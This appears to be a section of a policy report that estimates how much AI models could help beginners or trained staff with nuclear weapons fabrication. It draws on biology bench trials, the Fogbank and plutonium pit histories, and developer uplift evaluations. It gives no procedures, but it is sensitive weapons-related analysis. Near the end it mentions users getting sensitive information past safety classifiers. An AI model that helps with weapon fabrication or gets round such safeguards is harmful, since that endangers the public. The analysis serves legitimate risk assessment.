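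### Feedback in the biology trials

Participants in the biology trials got better feedback than most beginners would. Volunteers in the Los Alamos pilot could look for overnight growth on a plate, and on the second day they got a numerical reading of bacterial growth from an instrument that measures how cloudy a liquid is.

The trial by Hong and colleagues had more instruments. In the micropipetting warm-up, participants prepared 15 samples of dye, and a plate reader (a machine that measures how much light a sample absorbs) showed how far each was from the correct value. In cell culture, an automated counter counted the cells and measured the share still alive. In cloning, participants could send up to four samples a day of each of the two pieces of DNA they were building for sequencing, and they received the full sequences within 24 hours.

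Even so, some failures were slow to appear or hard to interpret. To pass cell culture, participants had to move the cells to fresh dishes three times in a row and keep them healthy throughout, so a careless step early on might not show for days. Cloning involves several steps before sequencing. If no bacteria grow on the plate, any of those steps could have failed, and there is nothing to send for sequencing.

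In virus production, the visible signal was only a rough guide to the final result. Cells that took up the supplied DNA glowed green, and the organisers used the share of glowing cells as the partial goal. The final test counted copies of the viral genome, which are not visible, and some people passed it without reaching the partial goal.

Cloning had the most exact feedback of any core task, yet fewer than one in five people in either group completed it. A sequence report can show that the DNA is wrong, but a novice still has to work out which choices caused the error and what to do instead.

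Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future trials use incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples to create a problem that people without AI would find hard to diagnose. Such a trial would show whether models help people trace hidden faults, which neither the pilot nor the larger trial set out to measure.

### A model that works from measured results

The clearest example of AI benefiting from quick numerical results comes from an AI developer. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how the company and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a standard, harmless cloning reaction. The model proposed changes, scientists carried them out, and the model received the results. The scientists answered clarifying questions but gave it no other guidance.

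OpenAI chose the reaction partly because it gives good feedback. It has few, well-defined ingredients, a cycle takes one or two days, and success is measured by a single number, the count of bacterial colonies that grow from a fixed amount of DNA. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the reaction. The scientists compared each with the standard method and gave the best results to the model for the next round. The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard one.

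That figure combines two improvements, and most of the gain came from the one where the model did not learn from feedback. The five rounds on the reaction itself made it 2.6 times as efficient. Separately, GPT-5 proposed 13 changes to the way bacteria take up the DNA, all in one batch. The scientists tested each one once and kept the best, which gave a 36-fold gain. A model can therefore be useful without learning from the results, as long as somebody can easily test many of its ideas.

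Fast results were also misleading at first, because the team measured each version only once during the search and some high scores were partly luck. When they retested the eight best reactions, many had smaller effects. A beginner who changes something, sees one good result and moves on can make the same error, and a model that receives only that result cannot correct it.

The original result could not show why the new reaction worked, so the scientists ran it again without one or both of the two proteins the model had added. Either protein alone made the reaction worse than the standard method, while the two together improved it. Running several more tests with one thing changed at a time is practical when a run takes a day or two and uses little material.

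In a further test, a robot carried out the standard method and one of the improved versions side by side. It produced about a tenth as many colonies as the scientists did, but the improved version still outperformed the standard one by a factor of 2.13, close to the scientists' 2.39. This suggests that a clumsy beginner could also learn which of two methods works better by running both together, though a robot's handling errors are probably more consistent than a beginner's.

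The experiment shows that a model can use measured results, but it didn't measure uplift. Trained scientists did the bench work, and no comparison group tried to improve the reaction without AI. OpenAI also ran the test on its own model.

### Precision engineering

A machinist can measure a part within minutes of cutting it and compare each reading with the drawing. This feedback is faster than any in the biology trials. The measurements also show which surface is wrong, in which direction and by how much, whereas a colony count reflects the combined result of a whole series of steps. A learner can type the measurements to a model without describing what anything looks like, so AI coaching may be easier in precision engineering than in cell work.

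Micropipetting is the closest equivalent to machining in the biology trials, because it is a hand skill that quickly gives a numerical result. People with models needed fewer attempts, but about the same share eventually succeeded with or without them. If machining works the same way, a model would help people learn faster without greatly increasing how many can learn. This is a guess from one warm-up task, since nobody has published a comparable trial with machinists.

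The advantage depends on using good measuring equipment properly. If an instrument's error is as large as the tolerance on the drawing, its readings cannot show whether the part is acceptable. A beginner who measures badly gives the model a wrong number, and the model may recommend a correction for a fault that doesn't exist. The error would go undetected unless the learner measured again in another way.

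Measurements also leave some questions open. Livermore's designers, for example, had to judge whether scratched parts were still usable. A photograph would show a scratch clearly, but whether it matters depends on what the part has to do, and a model would need that information too.

### Nuclear metallurgy

Part of the work in nuclear metallurgy resembles machining, because people can measure a metal part's size and shape. But metal can also have faults beneath its surface, such as a cavity inside an ordinary foundry casting that looks perfect. Cutting the casting open shows the cavity but ruins the casting, so manufacturers use methods such as X-rays and ultrasound instead. These methods need equipment and someone who can interpret the results, which a beginner also has to learn to do.

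This makes the feedback poorer than in machining, though not necessarily much slower. A learner who cannot look inside the metal may discover a fault only when the part fails, or never, so for that learner the environment is wicked in Hogarth's sense.

Other faults develop as a weapon ages. FPIF, a foreign-policy website, reports that the anthropologist Joseph Masco described American weapons scientists as "gerontologists" who study how warheads grow old. It also quotes an official who explained that the laboratories knew how to design new weapons but not how to certify old ones. Feedback on ageing can take decades, longer than many careers, and no coach can speed it up. This delay matters most to a government that wants to keep weapons for a long time, so it is a weaker obstacle for anyone with more limited aims.

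A model's usefulness here depends on what has been published. Much has been written about faults in common industrial metals, so a model could explain the general kinds of fault and how industry looks for them. Much less has been published about plutonium. A model could still reason from common metals, but neither its answers nor the learner's own knowledge would show where plutonium behaves differently.

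### Explosives work

In explosives work, a test firing shows the result immediately but destroys the piece, along with much of the evidence of what was wrong with it. Workers can catch some faults beforehand by weighing and measuring the piece and looking for cracks, but others may show only when it is fired.

Manufacturers of ordinary munitions test a few items from a batch and draw conclusions about the rest. This method relies on the items being nearly alike, as they usually are when an experienced team follows a stable process. A beginner's work varies more, so each test reveals less about the next piece. If one piece in five were faulty, two test firings would both succeed 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), giving the learner reason to think that all was well.

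After a failed test, a model could suggest what might have gone wrong, but it would have little evidence beyond the learner's memory of how he made the piece. In the cloning reaction, scientists could repeat the procedure without one ingredient and compare the results. Repeating an explosives test that way uses up a piece each time and can injure people.

### The finished weapon

The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have had to judge whole weapons from tests of their parts, computer models and the results of earlier tests. *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (Gusterson, 2005) uses "involution" to mean the withering of a field of knowledge, and applies the term to three generations of nuclear weapons scientists. A programme outside the established nuclear states would have even less to learn from, because it would have no test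 record of its own.

Even the parts of a weapon can be hard to judge without realistic tests. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an example from the refurbishment of the B61 bomb. The National Nuclear Security Administration planned to reuse a plastic from the old bombs, and assumed it could design a component with computer modelling and confirm the design with one physical test. Further tests showed that the plastic did not work properly under certain conditions. The agency spent $11 million trying to develop a replacement but could not make one that met the requirements.

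The military then dropped the requirement. Its conditions came from specifications written in the 1960s and no longer matched how the Air Force would use the bomb, so the old plastic was good enough. A test result is a fault only if it falls short of a requirement, and here specialists who had every test result had been using the wrong requirement. A beginner, with or without a model, may not know what the requirements are.

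The lack of a full weapon test may not be decisive. The foreign programmes that MacKenzie and Spinardi examined seem to have learned enough beforehand for their first full tests to succeed, though they had large staffs.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. It is the best-documented case of a nuclear programme trying to repeat old work from written records, though it belongs to none of the three crafts. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it around 1989. In 2000, the NNSA decided to make it again to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines.

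According to GAO, the agency had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and the government had dismantled the production facilities except for a small pilot plant. Managers listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. They planned to build a new facility early and to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. They also considered a substitute material but dropped it, partly because they had made Fogbank before and were confident they could do so again.

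Los Alamos later published its own account in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, an article on a defence news site, reports that staff reconstructed the process from historical records because most of the original workers were no longer available. The first product was better than the original by an ordinary measure of quality, but the new process had removed a characteristic the warhead depended on. The team then changed the process to restore it.

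Anyone judging the new material by general standards of workmanship would have thought the work had gone well. The staff could discover the problem only because they had a demanding test of the material's fitness for its purpose, and perhaps because the country still had warheads containing the original. A beginner would have neither. A language model trained on the same records would probably have recommended the same process, because the records did not lead specialists to the characteristic that mattered.

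The warning also came late. GAO reports that the agency found problems in the final batches in March 2007, six months before it was due to finish the first refurbished warhead. Despite an emergency effort called "Code Blue", the agency finished that warhead a year late, in September 2008. GAO puts the additional cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing Fogbank production, $23 million to developing a substitute and $24 million to keeping another plant ready to assemble the warheads.

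The pilot plant worked on Fogbank from 2000 to 2003, when the agency moved the money to other weapons, and started again in 2004. The later work showed that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality. GAO concluded that the agency had missed chances to learn more in this way before full production. Like the one-day cycles in the cloning experiment, small trial runs would have let people make their mistakes while there was still time to respond.

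GAO wrote that the NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". The NNSA rejected this in a list of questions and answers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces in full. It said it had not forgotten the recipe and had met the usual difficulties of starting a complex production process from scratch, but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had made the task harder.

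Each side had reasons to tell the story as it did. The NNSA had to reassure Congress and the Navy. NukeWatch favours disarmament, and its post *Curating the Stockpile* points out that others had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for an entirely new warhead. The post argues instead that the agency only had to give the work some priority.

The dates give NukeWatch some support. The managers had estimated that relearning the process would take two years once the new facility opened. It opened about a year late, in roughly early 2006, and the agency says that it was making Fogbank successfully by spring 2008, so the relearning took about as long as expected. GAO observes that the facility's delay almost exactly matched the delay in the warhead. Poor management therefore explains much of the lateness, but not why the first batches were wrong. Los Alamos's account is the most informative on that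 point because it describes a gap that following the records did not fill.

The case involves an organisation with skilled staff, so it does not measure how hard a beginner would find such work. It fits Dennis's description of how missing know-how slows a programme without stopping it. The difficulty may return. TWZ reports that a GAO official told Congress in March 2020 that future warheads would need explosives the NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

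### What a photograph or a reading can show

A photograph can help to detect a fault only if it would look different when the fault was present. Statisticians measure this with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the fault exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the fault does not. The rule for updating a belief is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

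Suppose 30% of an apprentice's castings in an ordinary foundry have a hidden cavity that doesn't change how they look from outside. A photograph then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance of a cavity is still 30% after any model analyzes the picture. Now suppose an X-ray flags 80% of the castings with a cavity and 10% of the sound ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the chance of a cavity to about 77%. If the casting passes, the chance falls to about 9%.

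A more capable model can pick up fainter signs in a photograph, but it cannot detect a flaw that leaves no sign there. A model that has read many accounts of failures could still make a better first estimate than the apprentice of how common a cavity is, or explain that the photograph is not enough to tell and suggest a check that would be. Engineers normally work this way, and it is often more useful than a verdict on the photograph.

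A model could also look for the mistake in the learner's account of what he did, but people leave out details they think are unimportant. The Iranian assembly workers, for instance, would have been unlikely to mention their everyday habit to a chatbot. A model that watched a whole session on video might catch some of what a learner omits.

A learner may take a comment on the work's appearance as approval of the whole. Models in the suturing study correctly declined to score knot security, since a confident score would have given false reassurance.

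Instrument readings are better evidence, and models can already handle them, as the cloning experiment showed. But the learner must have the instrument, use it correctly and know what a good reading is. Where faults are hidden, a model therefore helps people most if they already have measuring equipment and some experience with it. The biology trials recruited complete beginners, who seldom have both.

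## What does a mistake cost, and how many attempts does it leave?

Finding a fault helps learners only if they can try again. Participants in the biology trials nearly always could. In nuclear fabrication, a failed attempt may use up material that is hard to replace, close a building for years or kill someone. The number of attempts left affects how much AI can help, though not always in the expected direction.

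### Cheap attempts in the biology trials

Mistakes had few consequences in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Participants could work on several tasks in parallel and submit several samples at once, so ruining a dish of cells did not delay their cloning. The warm-up task served as an entry test, but participants who had not met its standard by the tenth day could start cell culture and cloning anyway and keep practising the warm-up for the rest of the trial. The human cells had tested negative for pathogens and the bacteria were a harmless strain, so a mistake was unlikely to hurt anyone.

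Time still limited them. An attempt at cell culture takes many days, so "unlimited" in practice meant a handful.

### Why retries make AI look less useful

The examples in this section use invented numbers and don't describe any particular craft. Suppose a beginner succeeds on 5% of attempts without AI and 7% with it, and that attempts are independent. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

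| Attempts | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% | 1.40 |
| 5 | 23% | 30% | 1.35 |
| 20 | 64% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 50 | 92% | 97% | 1.05 |

AI improves each attempt by the same amount in every row, but the risk ratio falls towards 1 as the number of attempts grows, because most people who can keep trying eventually succeed without it. The absolute gain rises and then falls, from 2 percentage points after one attempt to about 12 after 20 and 5 after 50. Whether AI looks more or less useful when attempts are scarce therefore depends on the measure used.

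Micropipetting shows something like this pattern. About the same share of each group eventually passed, but people with models needed a median of five attempts and people without them needed eight. If every attempt had the same chance of success, those medians would mean that models made each attempt about one and a half times as likely to succeed. This estimate is crude because people improve with practice and the difference in attempts was not statistically significant. But a trial that lets people retry until they succeed can hide much of the benefit on each attempt. First-attempt results would be a better guide for work where attempts are scarce, and the tiny Los Alamos pilot is the only study that has published results of this kind.

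### Precision engineering and explosives work

Mistakes are less serious in precision engineering than in any other nuclear craft. A learner who cuts too deeply into ordinary metal loses a piece of stock and some hours, and can usually start again the same day. The same slip on the last cut wastes all the earlier work, including other people's, and the loss is greater if the material is expensive. A model that helped equally at every stage would therefore save far more at the end of a job than at the beginning.

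Explosives work is different because a mistake can kill the learner. On 30 March 1977, an explosion during machining killed three people and destroyed the machining facility at the Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles its nuclear weapons. *Building 11-14A Incident Investigation* (Slape, 1979) explains how hard it was to establish the cause. A federal board began work immediately and concluded that one or more of four probable causes were responsible. The company that ran the plant then ran a second inquiry with help from the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories. It considered four further possibilities, settled on a single most probable cause, and published its report two years after the explosion.

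The people killed were working at an established plant, so the accident does not measure the risk to beginners, which is presumably higher. The plant and the laboratories could study the wreckage and change their practice, but the people closest to the error could not. A beginner working alone has no organisation to learn on his behalf. Feedback after an attempt was the most useful part of the biology trials for a learner, but a lone beginner may never get it, so a model could help mainly with advice given beforehand.

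### Plutonium work

Plutonium is dangerous to inhale and can catch fire on contact with air. Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores, or pits, in American weapons, had fires in 1957 and 1969. GAO notes that American nuclear research has had a number of fatal accidents since the 1940s. Some errors can set off an unintended chain reaction, known as a criticality accident.

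US Department of Energy sites have to account for plutonium to the gram or a tenth of a gram, so a learner there could not quietly discard a bad piece and start again. NNSA tries to recover and recycle all its scrap, so a spoilt piece in an established plant mostly wastes time. According to GAO, plutonium typically takes three months to pass through all the stages of making a pit, although a site can have several pits in progress at once. A group that could not recover its scrap would lose the metal as well.

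One team's error can also stop everyone else's work, whereas in the biology study, a participant who contaminated a dish did not stop the other 152 from working. Concerns about criticality and other safety matters contributed to a two-and-a-half-year shutdown of production work in the Los Alamos plutonium facility, from 2013 to 2016, and to NNSA's decision to replace the contractor that ran the laboratory.

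One weakness of this comparison is that regulators closed the facility, whereas a secret programme would have no regulator. Such a programme could continue after an incident that would stop Los Alamos, so it might make more attempts in a given time. But without the protection of safety rules, its workers would be more likely to be injured or killed, which could also end its attempts.

### The long restart of pit production

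The United States has had to rebuild its ability to make pits, and official records show that even a rich country can have few attempts at such work. Rocky Flats could make more than 1,000 pits a year until 1989, when federal agents raided the plant over alleged environmental violations and production stopped. *US continues push to restart plutonium pit production* (Scoles, 2021) reports that the clean-up lasted until 2005 and cost $7 billion. Environmental failures had ended the country's regular supply of a part that the plant's workers knew how to make.

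In 1996, the Department of Energy chose Los Alamos to take over pit production. The department's original goal was to make pits fit for use in weapons, known as war reserve pits, by 2001. GAO reported in November 1998 that the department still could not make them. Los Alamos announced its first pit for the W88, a submarine warhead, in April 2003. The work had taken eight years, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003), and the laboratory did not expect the pit to be fully certified until 2007.

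Los Alamos made 11 pits in 2007, of which eight were war reserve. The other three weren't failures, as two were for a study of how pits age and one was for destructive testing to check the quality of the rest. NNSA planned to make 31 pits in the whole production run, with 18 for weapons, seven for the ageing study, four for quality control and two as spares. Checking therefore used up attempts, which it hardly ever did in the biology trials, where a participant who sent off a small sample of DNA still had the rest. Even the 18 pits for weapons were replacements for pits destroyed by inspection. NNSA explained in 2007 that some inspections of existing weapons destroy the pit, and that Rocky Flats had not made enough W88 pits to allow for this.

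GAO put spending on the programme at about $1.29 billion for 2001 to 2007. This figure excludes almost $300 million of directly related work and a share of more than $1 billion in supporting costs, such as security and waste processing. About 430 full-time staff worked on the programme. In August 2007, the laboratory had to stop temporarily because its storage vault had no room for more pits.

Los Alamos stopped again in 2012 because it had made all the pits needed. NNSA approved the next war reserve pit, the first for the new W87-1 warhead, on 1 October 2024 (NNSA, 2024). Before then, experience with development builds had led the agency and its laboratories to choose a version of the design that was easier to make. NNSA's *Los Alamos Pit-Production Status and Plans* (2023) describes this change, which was possible only because a potential military requirement had disappeared, and which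 delayed the first finished pit. An organisation can sometimes make a difficult task easier, but the biology participants could not because their pass marks were fixed.

John Benner, who ran weapons production at Los Alamos, told Spivey (2024, *We have commenced war-reserve pit production*) that staff learn by doing and find ways to reduce scrap as production continues. But they can learn this way only when the production areas are available. The areas were available for only 19 weeks in 2021 and about 33 weeks by 2024, and the laboratory needs 40 to meet its target of 30 pits a year.

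The law required at least 10 war reserve pits in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the agency had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to say, citing classification. The laboratory's director said in January 2026 that it had exceeded all its objectives, according to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*, but he would not give the number. The public records also don't include how many pieces workers spoiled, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate per attempt.

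These dates are a poor measure of how hard the craft is to learn. The government proposed and dropped several larger plants, demand was low for years, and much of the delay came from problems with buildings. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) links overruns on NNSA's construction projects to weak management by contractors, poor work by suppliers and rising prices. In March 2022, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that no amount of funding would let the agency reach 80 pits a year by 2030. An AI coach might have helped staff solve technical problems sooner, but it could not have enlarged the vault or reopened the plant.

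### When a failure can end the effort

A serious accident, or the loss of the last usable material, ends the whole effort. To see what this does to uplift, suppose that each failure ends the effort with probability c, and that attempts are again independent. Each attempt then has three possible results. The beginner succeeds with probability p, fails for good with probability c(1 − p), or fails and tries again with the same chances as before. The third result only postpones the outcome, so the chance of eventual success is the first probability as a share of the first two:

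p / (p + c(1 − p))

With c = 0.3, the beginner makes about three attempts on average before succeeding or having to stop. The chance of eventual success is 15% without AI (p = 5%) and 20% with it (p = 7%), a risk ratio of 1.34. If failures were less serious, with c = 0.05, the chances would be 51% and 60%, and the ratio would be 1.17. More serious failures therefore lower the chance of success with or without AI, but raise the ratio towards the 1.4 that AI gives on a single attempt.

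The arithmetic supports the conclusion that most beginners will fail at plutonium or explosives work with or without AI, because the work is unforgiving. In the example, four in five still fail with AI. This does not imply that AI will help beginners less there than in biology.

AI might also change c. Suppose a model did not improve the beginner's skill, leaving p at 5%, but helped him avoid some of the worst mistakes, so that c fell from 0.3 to 0.2. His chance of eventual success would rise from 15% to 21%, a slightly larger gain than the improvement in skill produced. None of the biology trials could have detected this kind of help, because almost nothing a participant did could end his part in the trial.

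### Small gains over a long sequence

Many fabrication jobs are a long series of steps in which the worker can't go back to an earlier one. Suppose a job has ten independent steps and a beginner gets one try at each. If he has an 80% chance of success at each step without AI, his chance of completing all ten is 10.7%. If AI raises his chance at each step to 85%, his chance of completing the job rises to 19.7%, a risk ratio of 1.83. The ratio at any single step is only about 1.06, but the ratios for the ten steps multiply together.

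A trial of one such step would probably miss the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85% at the conventional 5% significance level, researchers would need about 900 people in each group, roughly twelve times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Trials of separate skills could therefore find "no significant difference" even if success over the whole sequence nearly doubled.

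The figure of 1.83 depends heavily on its assumptions, and most realistic changes lower it:

- If the beginner can repeat each failed step once, the chances become 66% and 80%, and the ratio falls to 1.20.
- If AI helps at only five of the ten steps, the ratio is 1.35. Uneven help is likely, judging by the cloning and hacking results.
- If success depends mostly on the person, so that those who manage one step tend to manage them all, the ratio moves down towards the 1.06 of a single step. The few people who finished the biology trial's core tasks seem to have been good at everything, which points this way.

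The number of attempts available therefore matters more than the length of the job. Small gains at each step compound most when workers can't go back and repair a step, which is more common where materials are expensive than it was in the biology laboratory.

### Advice that is wrong and cannot be undone

In all of these examples, AI never makes an attempt worse. Suppose instead that one beginner in four gets confident but wrong advice that guarantees failure on the first attempt, while the other three benefit as before.

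With 20 attempts available, a beginner misled by the model loses one attempt, stops trusting the model and continues at his unaided success rate of 5% per attempt. Overall, 73% of beginners succeed with AI and 64% without it, so AI still helps. Now suppose that the wrong advice causes an accident that ends the effort at once, and that each other failure ends it with probability 0.3, as before. About 15% of beginners then succeed, with or without AI. The same rate of bad advice now cancels the whole benefit of AI, and any higher rate would leave beginners worse off with the model than with the internet alone.

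One bad step can do similar damage in a sequence. If AI raises the success rate on nine of ten steps from 80% to 85%, but wrong advice cuts the tenth to 40%, the chance of finishing falls from 10.7% to 9.3%. Cloning in the biology trial looks a little like this, because the group with models lost its lead at the last step.

These calculations count only the harm that AI adds, since the unaided 5% already includes beginners misled by videos and forum posts. A model is riskier because beginners may find its errors harder to notice, even after asking again, as the written biology tests and the suturing study suggest. Nobody has published an error rate for models advising on any of the three nuclear crafts, so we can't tell which side of the break-even point they would fall on.

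Learners can protect themselves by trying advice on a cheap substitute first, and established programmes do this on a large scale. NNSA is building a non-nuclear facility at its Savannah River Site in South Carolina to train people for pit production. Defense Daily's *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility* reports that officials marked the arrival of the facility's first equipment in September 2026. Trainees there can make their early mistakes without plutonium, but a harmless substitute can reveal only the mistakes that would show up in both materials.

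## Do the trials' participants and models resemble the nuclear case?

The Savannah River facility will train groups of people for an established programme. The beginners in the biology trials mostly worked alone, and they used models that developers have since replaced. These differences could change how much AI helps, with some increasing it and others reducing it.

### Who would be using the model

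To imitate a beginner with no outside help, Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them. Their trial is a fair model of a loner without contacts, but a poor one of the state programmes in the nuclear histories, which employed large specialist staffs for years. Even Theodore Taylor's small group, the nearest nuclear equivalent of the trial's participants, would have needed people with detailed knowledge of several fields.

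The outcome of interest also changes with trained staff. A trial of novices measures whether they finish at all. Most of the state programmes in the histories did finish, so AI might mainly have saved them time, money and failed attempts. The trial's main outcome measured none of these. Participants with models succeeded at cell culture several days earlier, but nobody knows how such a saving would scale over a project lasting years.

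### Why training could raise or lower uplift

Trained people might gain more than novices because they can use advice that novices can't. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts fit a model's suggestions into work they already understand, notice the wrong ones and ask more precise questions. They suggest this may be why trained researchers have reported better results with AI than the novices in their study did. Experts also need less help with manual skills, so a lack of knowledge more often holds them back.

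Arithmetic also suggests that trained people would gain more from AI than novices, except when they already succeed so often that, as with micropipetting, there is little room to improve. If AI multiplies everyone's chance of success by 1.4, a novice goes from 5% to 7% and a trained person from 50% to 70%, an absolute gain ten times as large.

Trained people might also gain less, because they already know much of what a model would tell them. In RAND's hacking study, AI raised completion of the easiest chain more among novices than among technical participants. How much trained people gain therefore depends largely on whether a model mostly adds to what they know or mostly repeats it.

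How much a model helps the same person may vary from question to question. When Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists probe its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, several independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this impression might come partly from people failing to spot errors outside their own field. A machinist might learn little from a model about machining and a good deal about chemistry, but be much less able to tell when the chemistry was wrong.

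Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit from models varied with participants' biology experience and found no clear sign that it did (P = 0.27). But 84% of participants scored 10 or below on a 30-point experience scale, so the test mostly compared beginners with slightly more experienced beginners.

### What trained biologists did on paper

The direct evidence on trained people comes from written tasks. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students, who answered questions about how someone might create a biological threat. Some of each group used GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest used only the internet. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now several generations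 old, so the study is mostly of historical interest, though it is one of the few that gave the same test to people with more and less training.

Anthropic has since run written trials with PhD-level biologists and described them in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Participants wrote a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus, and graders marked it against a rubric. The table gives the results from the card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). The last column, calculated for this report, divides the score by the uplift.

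| Model | Average score with the model | Uplift over internet only | Implied score without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 |

Scores rose by a third from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, but uplift barely changed. The Opus 4.5 groups had four days for the task, while the Opus 4 groups had two. The extra time probably helped people without a model too, so Anthropic compared each group with its own control group.

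The April 2026 card for Mythos Preview reports the number of critical failures, mistakes that would each ruin the whole procedure, out of a possible 18. Twelve biologists using the model averaged 4.3. Ten using the previous model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6, and ten using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The Opus 4.6 group may have done worse than the Opus 4.5 group because it had three days instead of four, and because averages from groups of ten vary a lot. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Some summaries quote average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without, but the card's text doesn't state them, so the failure count is the safer figure.

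Nobody in that trial wrote a complete protocol, and all but two of the protocols had at least four critical failures. In 2025 Anthropic said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal of growing capability, and Mythos Preview's 4.3 would have met that mark. By 2026 it was using a stricter threshold of 1.8. The change is defensible, because a single critical failure is enough to make the work fail, but "below the threshold" refers to different thresholds in the two cards.

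These biologists resemble one kind of nuclear recruit fairly well. They had scientific training but no weapons background, much like a metallurgist from civilian industry who has never handled plutonium. But the model could do the written task without them. Across five runs, Mythos Preview working alone with software tools averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used it. As in the written tests of novices, the trial may have measured the model more than the person. Anthropic warns that written protocols may correlate poorly with laboratory results, and that a large gap would remain between having even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

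### The missing bench trial

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have compared trained biologists with and without AI at the bench. In OpenAI's cloning experiment with GPT-5, trained scientists did the work, but no group worked without the model.

Part of the reason, the novice trial's co-author writes for METR, is that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and dangerous research needs closer oversight. The organisation that ran the novice trial still works mainly on novices. MATS's *Active Site* page for prospective research fellows describes a new novice study in 2026 and lists expert uplift only among other areas under consideration.

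The gap matters more as developers' assessments come to depend on how much models help experts. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its remaining question is whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, and the reviewers want it to run more evaluations with human participants. The problem is worse for nuclear work, because anyone estimating uplift for trained fabricators has to extrapolate from novices to trained people and from biology to metalwork, with no bench data for either step.

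### How far the models have moved

METR counts four frontier models launched during the novice trial in the summer of 2025. Participants got access to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so it can hardly have affected the results.

Models' scores on written tests have risen considerably since then. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.221, Opus 4.1 scored 0.429, Opus 4.5 scored 0.477 and Mythos Preview scored 0.574. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, its next model, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. These are Anthropic's conclusions about its own product, though it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger.

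The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is the strongest evidence that newer models would have changed the bench result. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people with models who requested cloning materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded, so a lack of manual skill seemed to have stopped the rest. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used a wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

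By a rough calculation, if better advice had led all 60 to choose correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people with models would have completed cloning. That is 32% of the group, against 18% of the internet group, and a risk ratio of about 1.8 instead of 0.85. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the bench, but it leaves out any help that a newer model would give with the manual steps. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did, an improvement that should matter most to novices.

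Even on these assumptions, correcting the models' largest known error changes the result for cloning from no measurable uplift to a moderate gain, and most people still fail.

### Why higher scores do not settle it

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on benchmarks that included cloning problems, yet the models still gave participants bad advice on cloning.

Two benchmarks of the same skill can also give opposite impressions. In 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 0.758 on a set of multiple-choice cloning questions, above the human baseline. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) requires complete cloning designs and protocols, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the protocol tasks. The failures seldom came from missing basic knowledge, and more often from errors that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check.

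GPT-6 Astra scores much higher with more tries. In ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of the 50 at least once. Somebody then has to recognise which attempt is right, an ability that novices lacked in the bench trial. An experienced person might get closer to the 36 solved tasks, and a novice closer to the 27%. If so, the same improvement in models could help trained people much more than beginners, and a repeat of the novice trial might miss most of the change.

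Outsiders can follow models' progress on virology questions almost month by month, but there is no comparable public record for nuclear work, including metallurgy. The NNSA has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks under a partnership that began in February 2024, but Anthropic receives only high-level metrics and guidance and does not publish the results.

The trial's models also ran without safety classifiers. A person seeking help with weapon parts might have to get past these classifiers or use a less capable model without them. Nobody knows how much this would reduce uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the written trial of novices, found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards, but it covered only biology and used models from 2025.

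### One learner and a team

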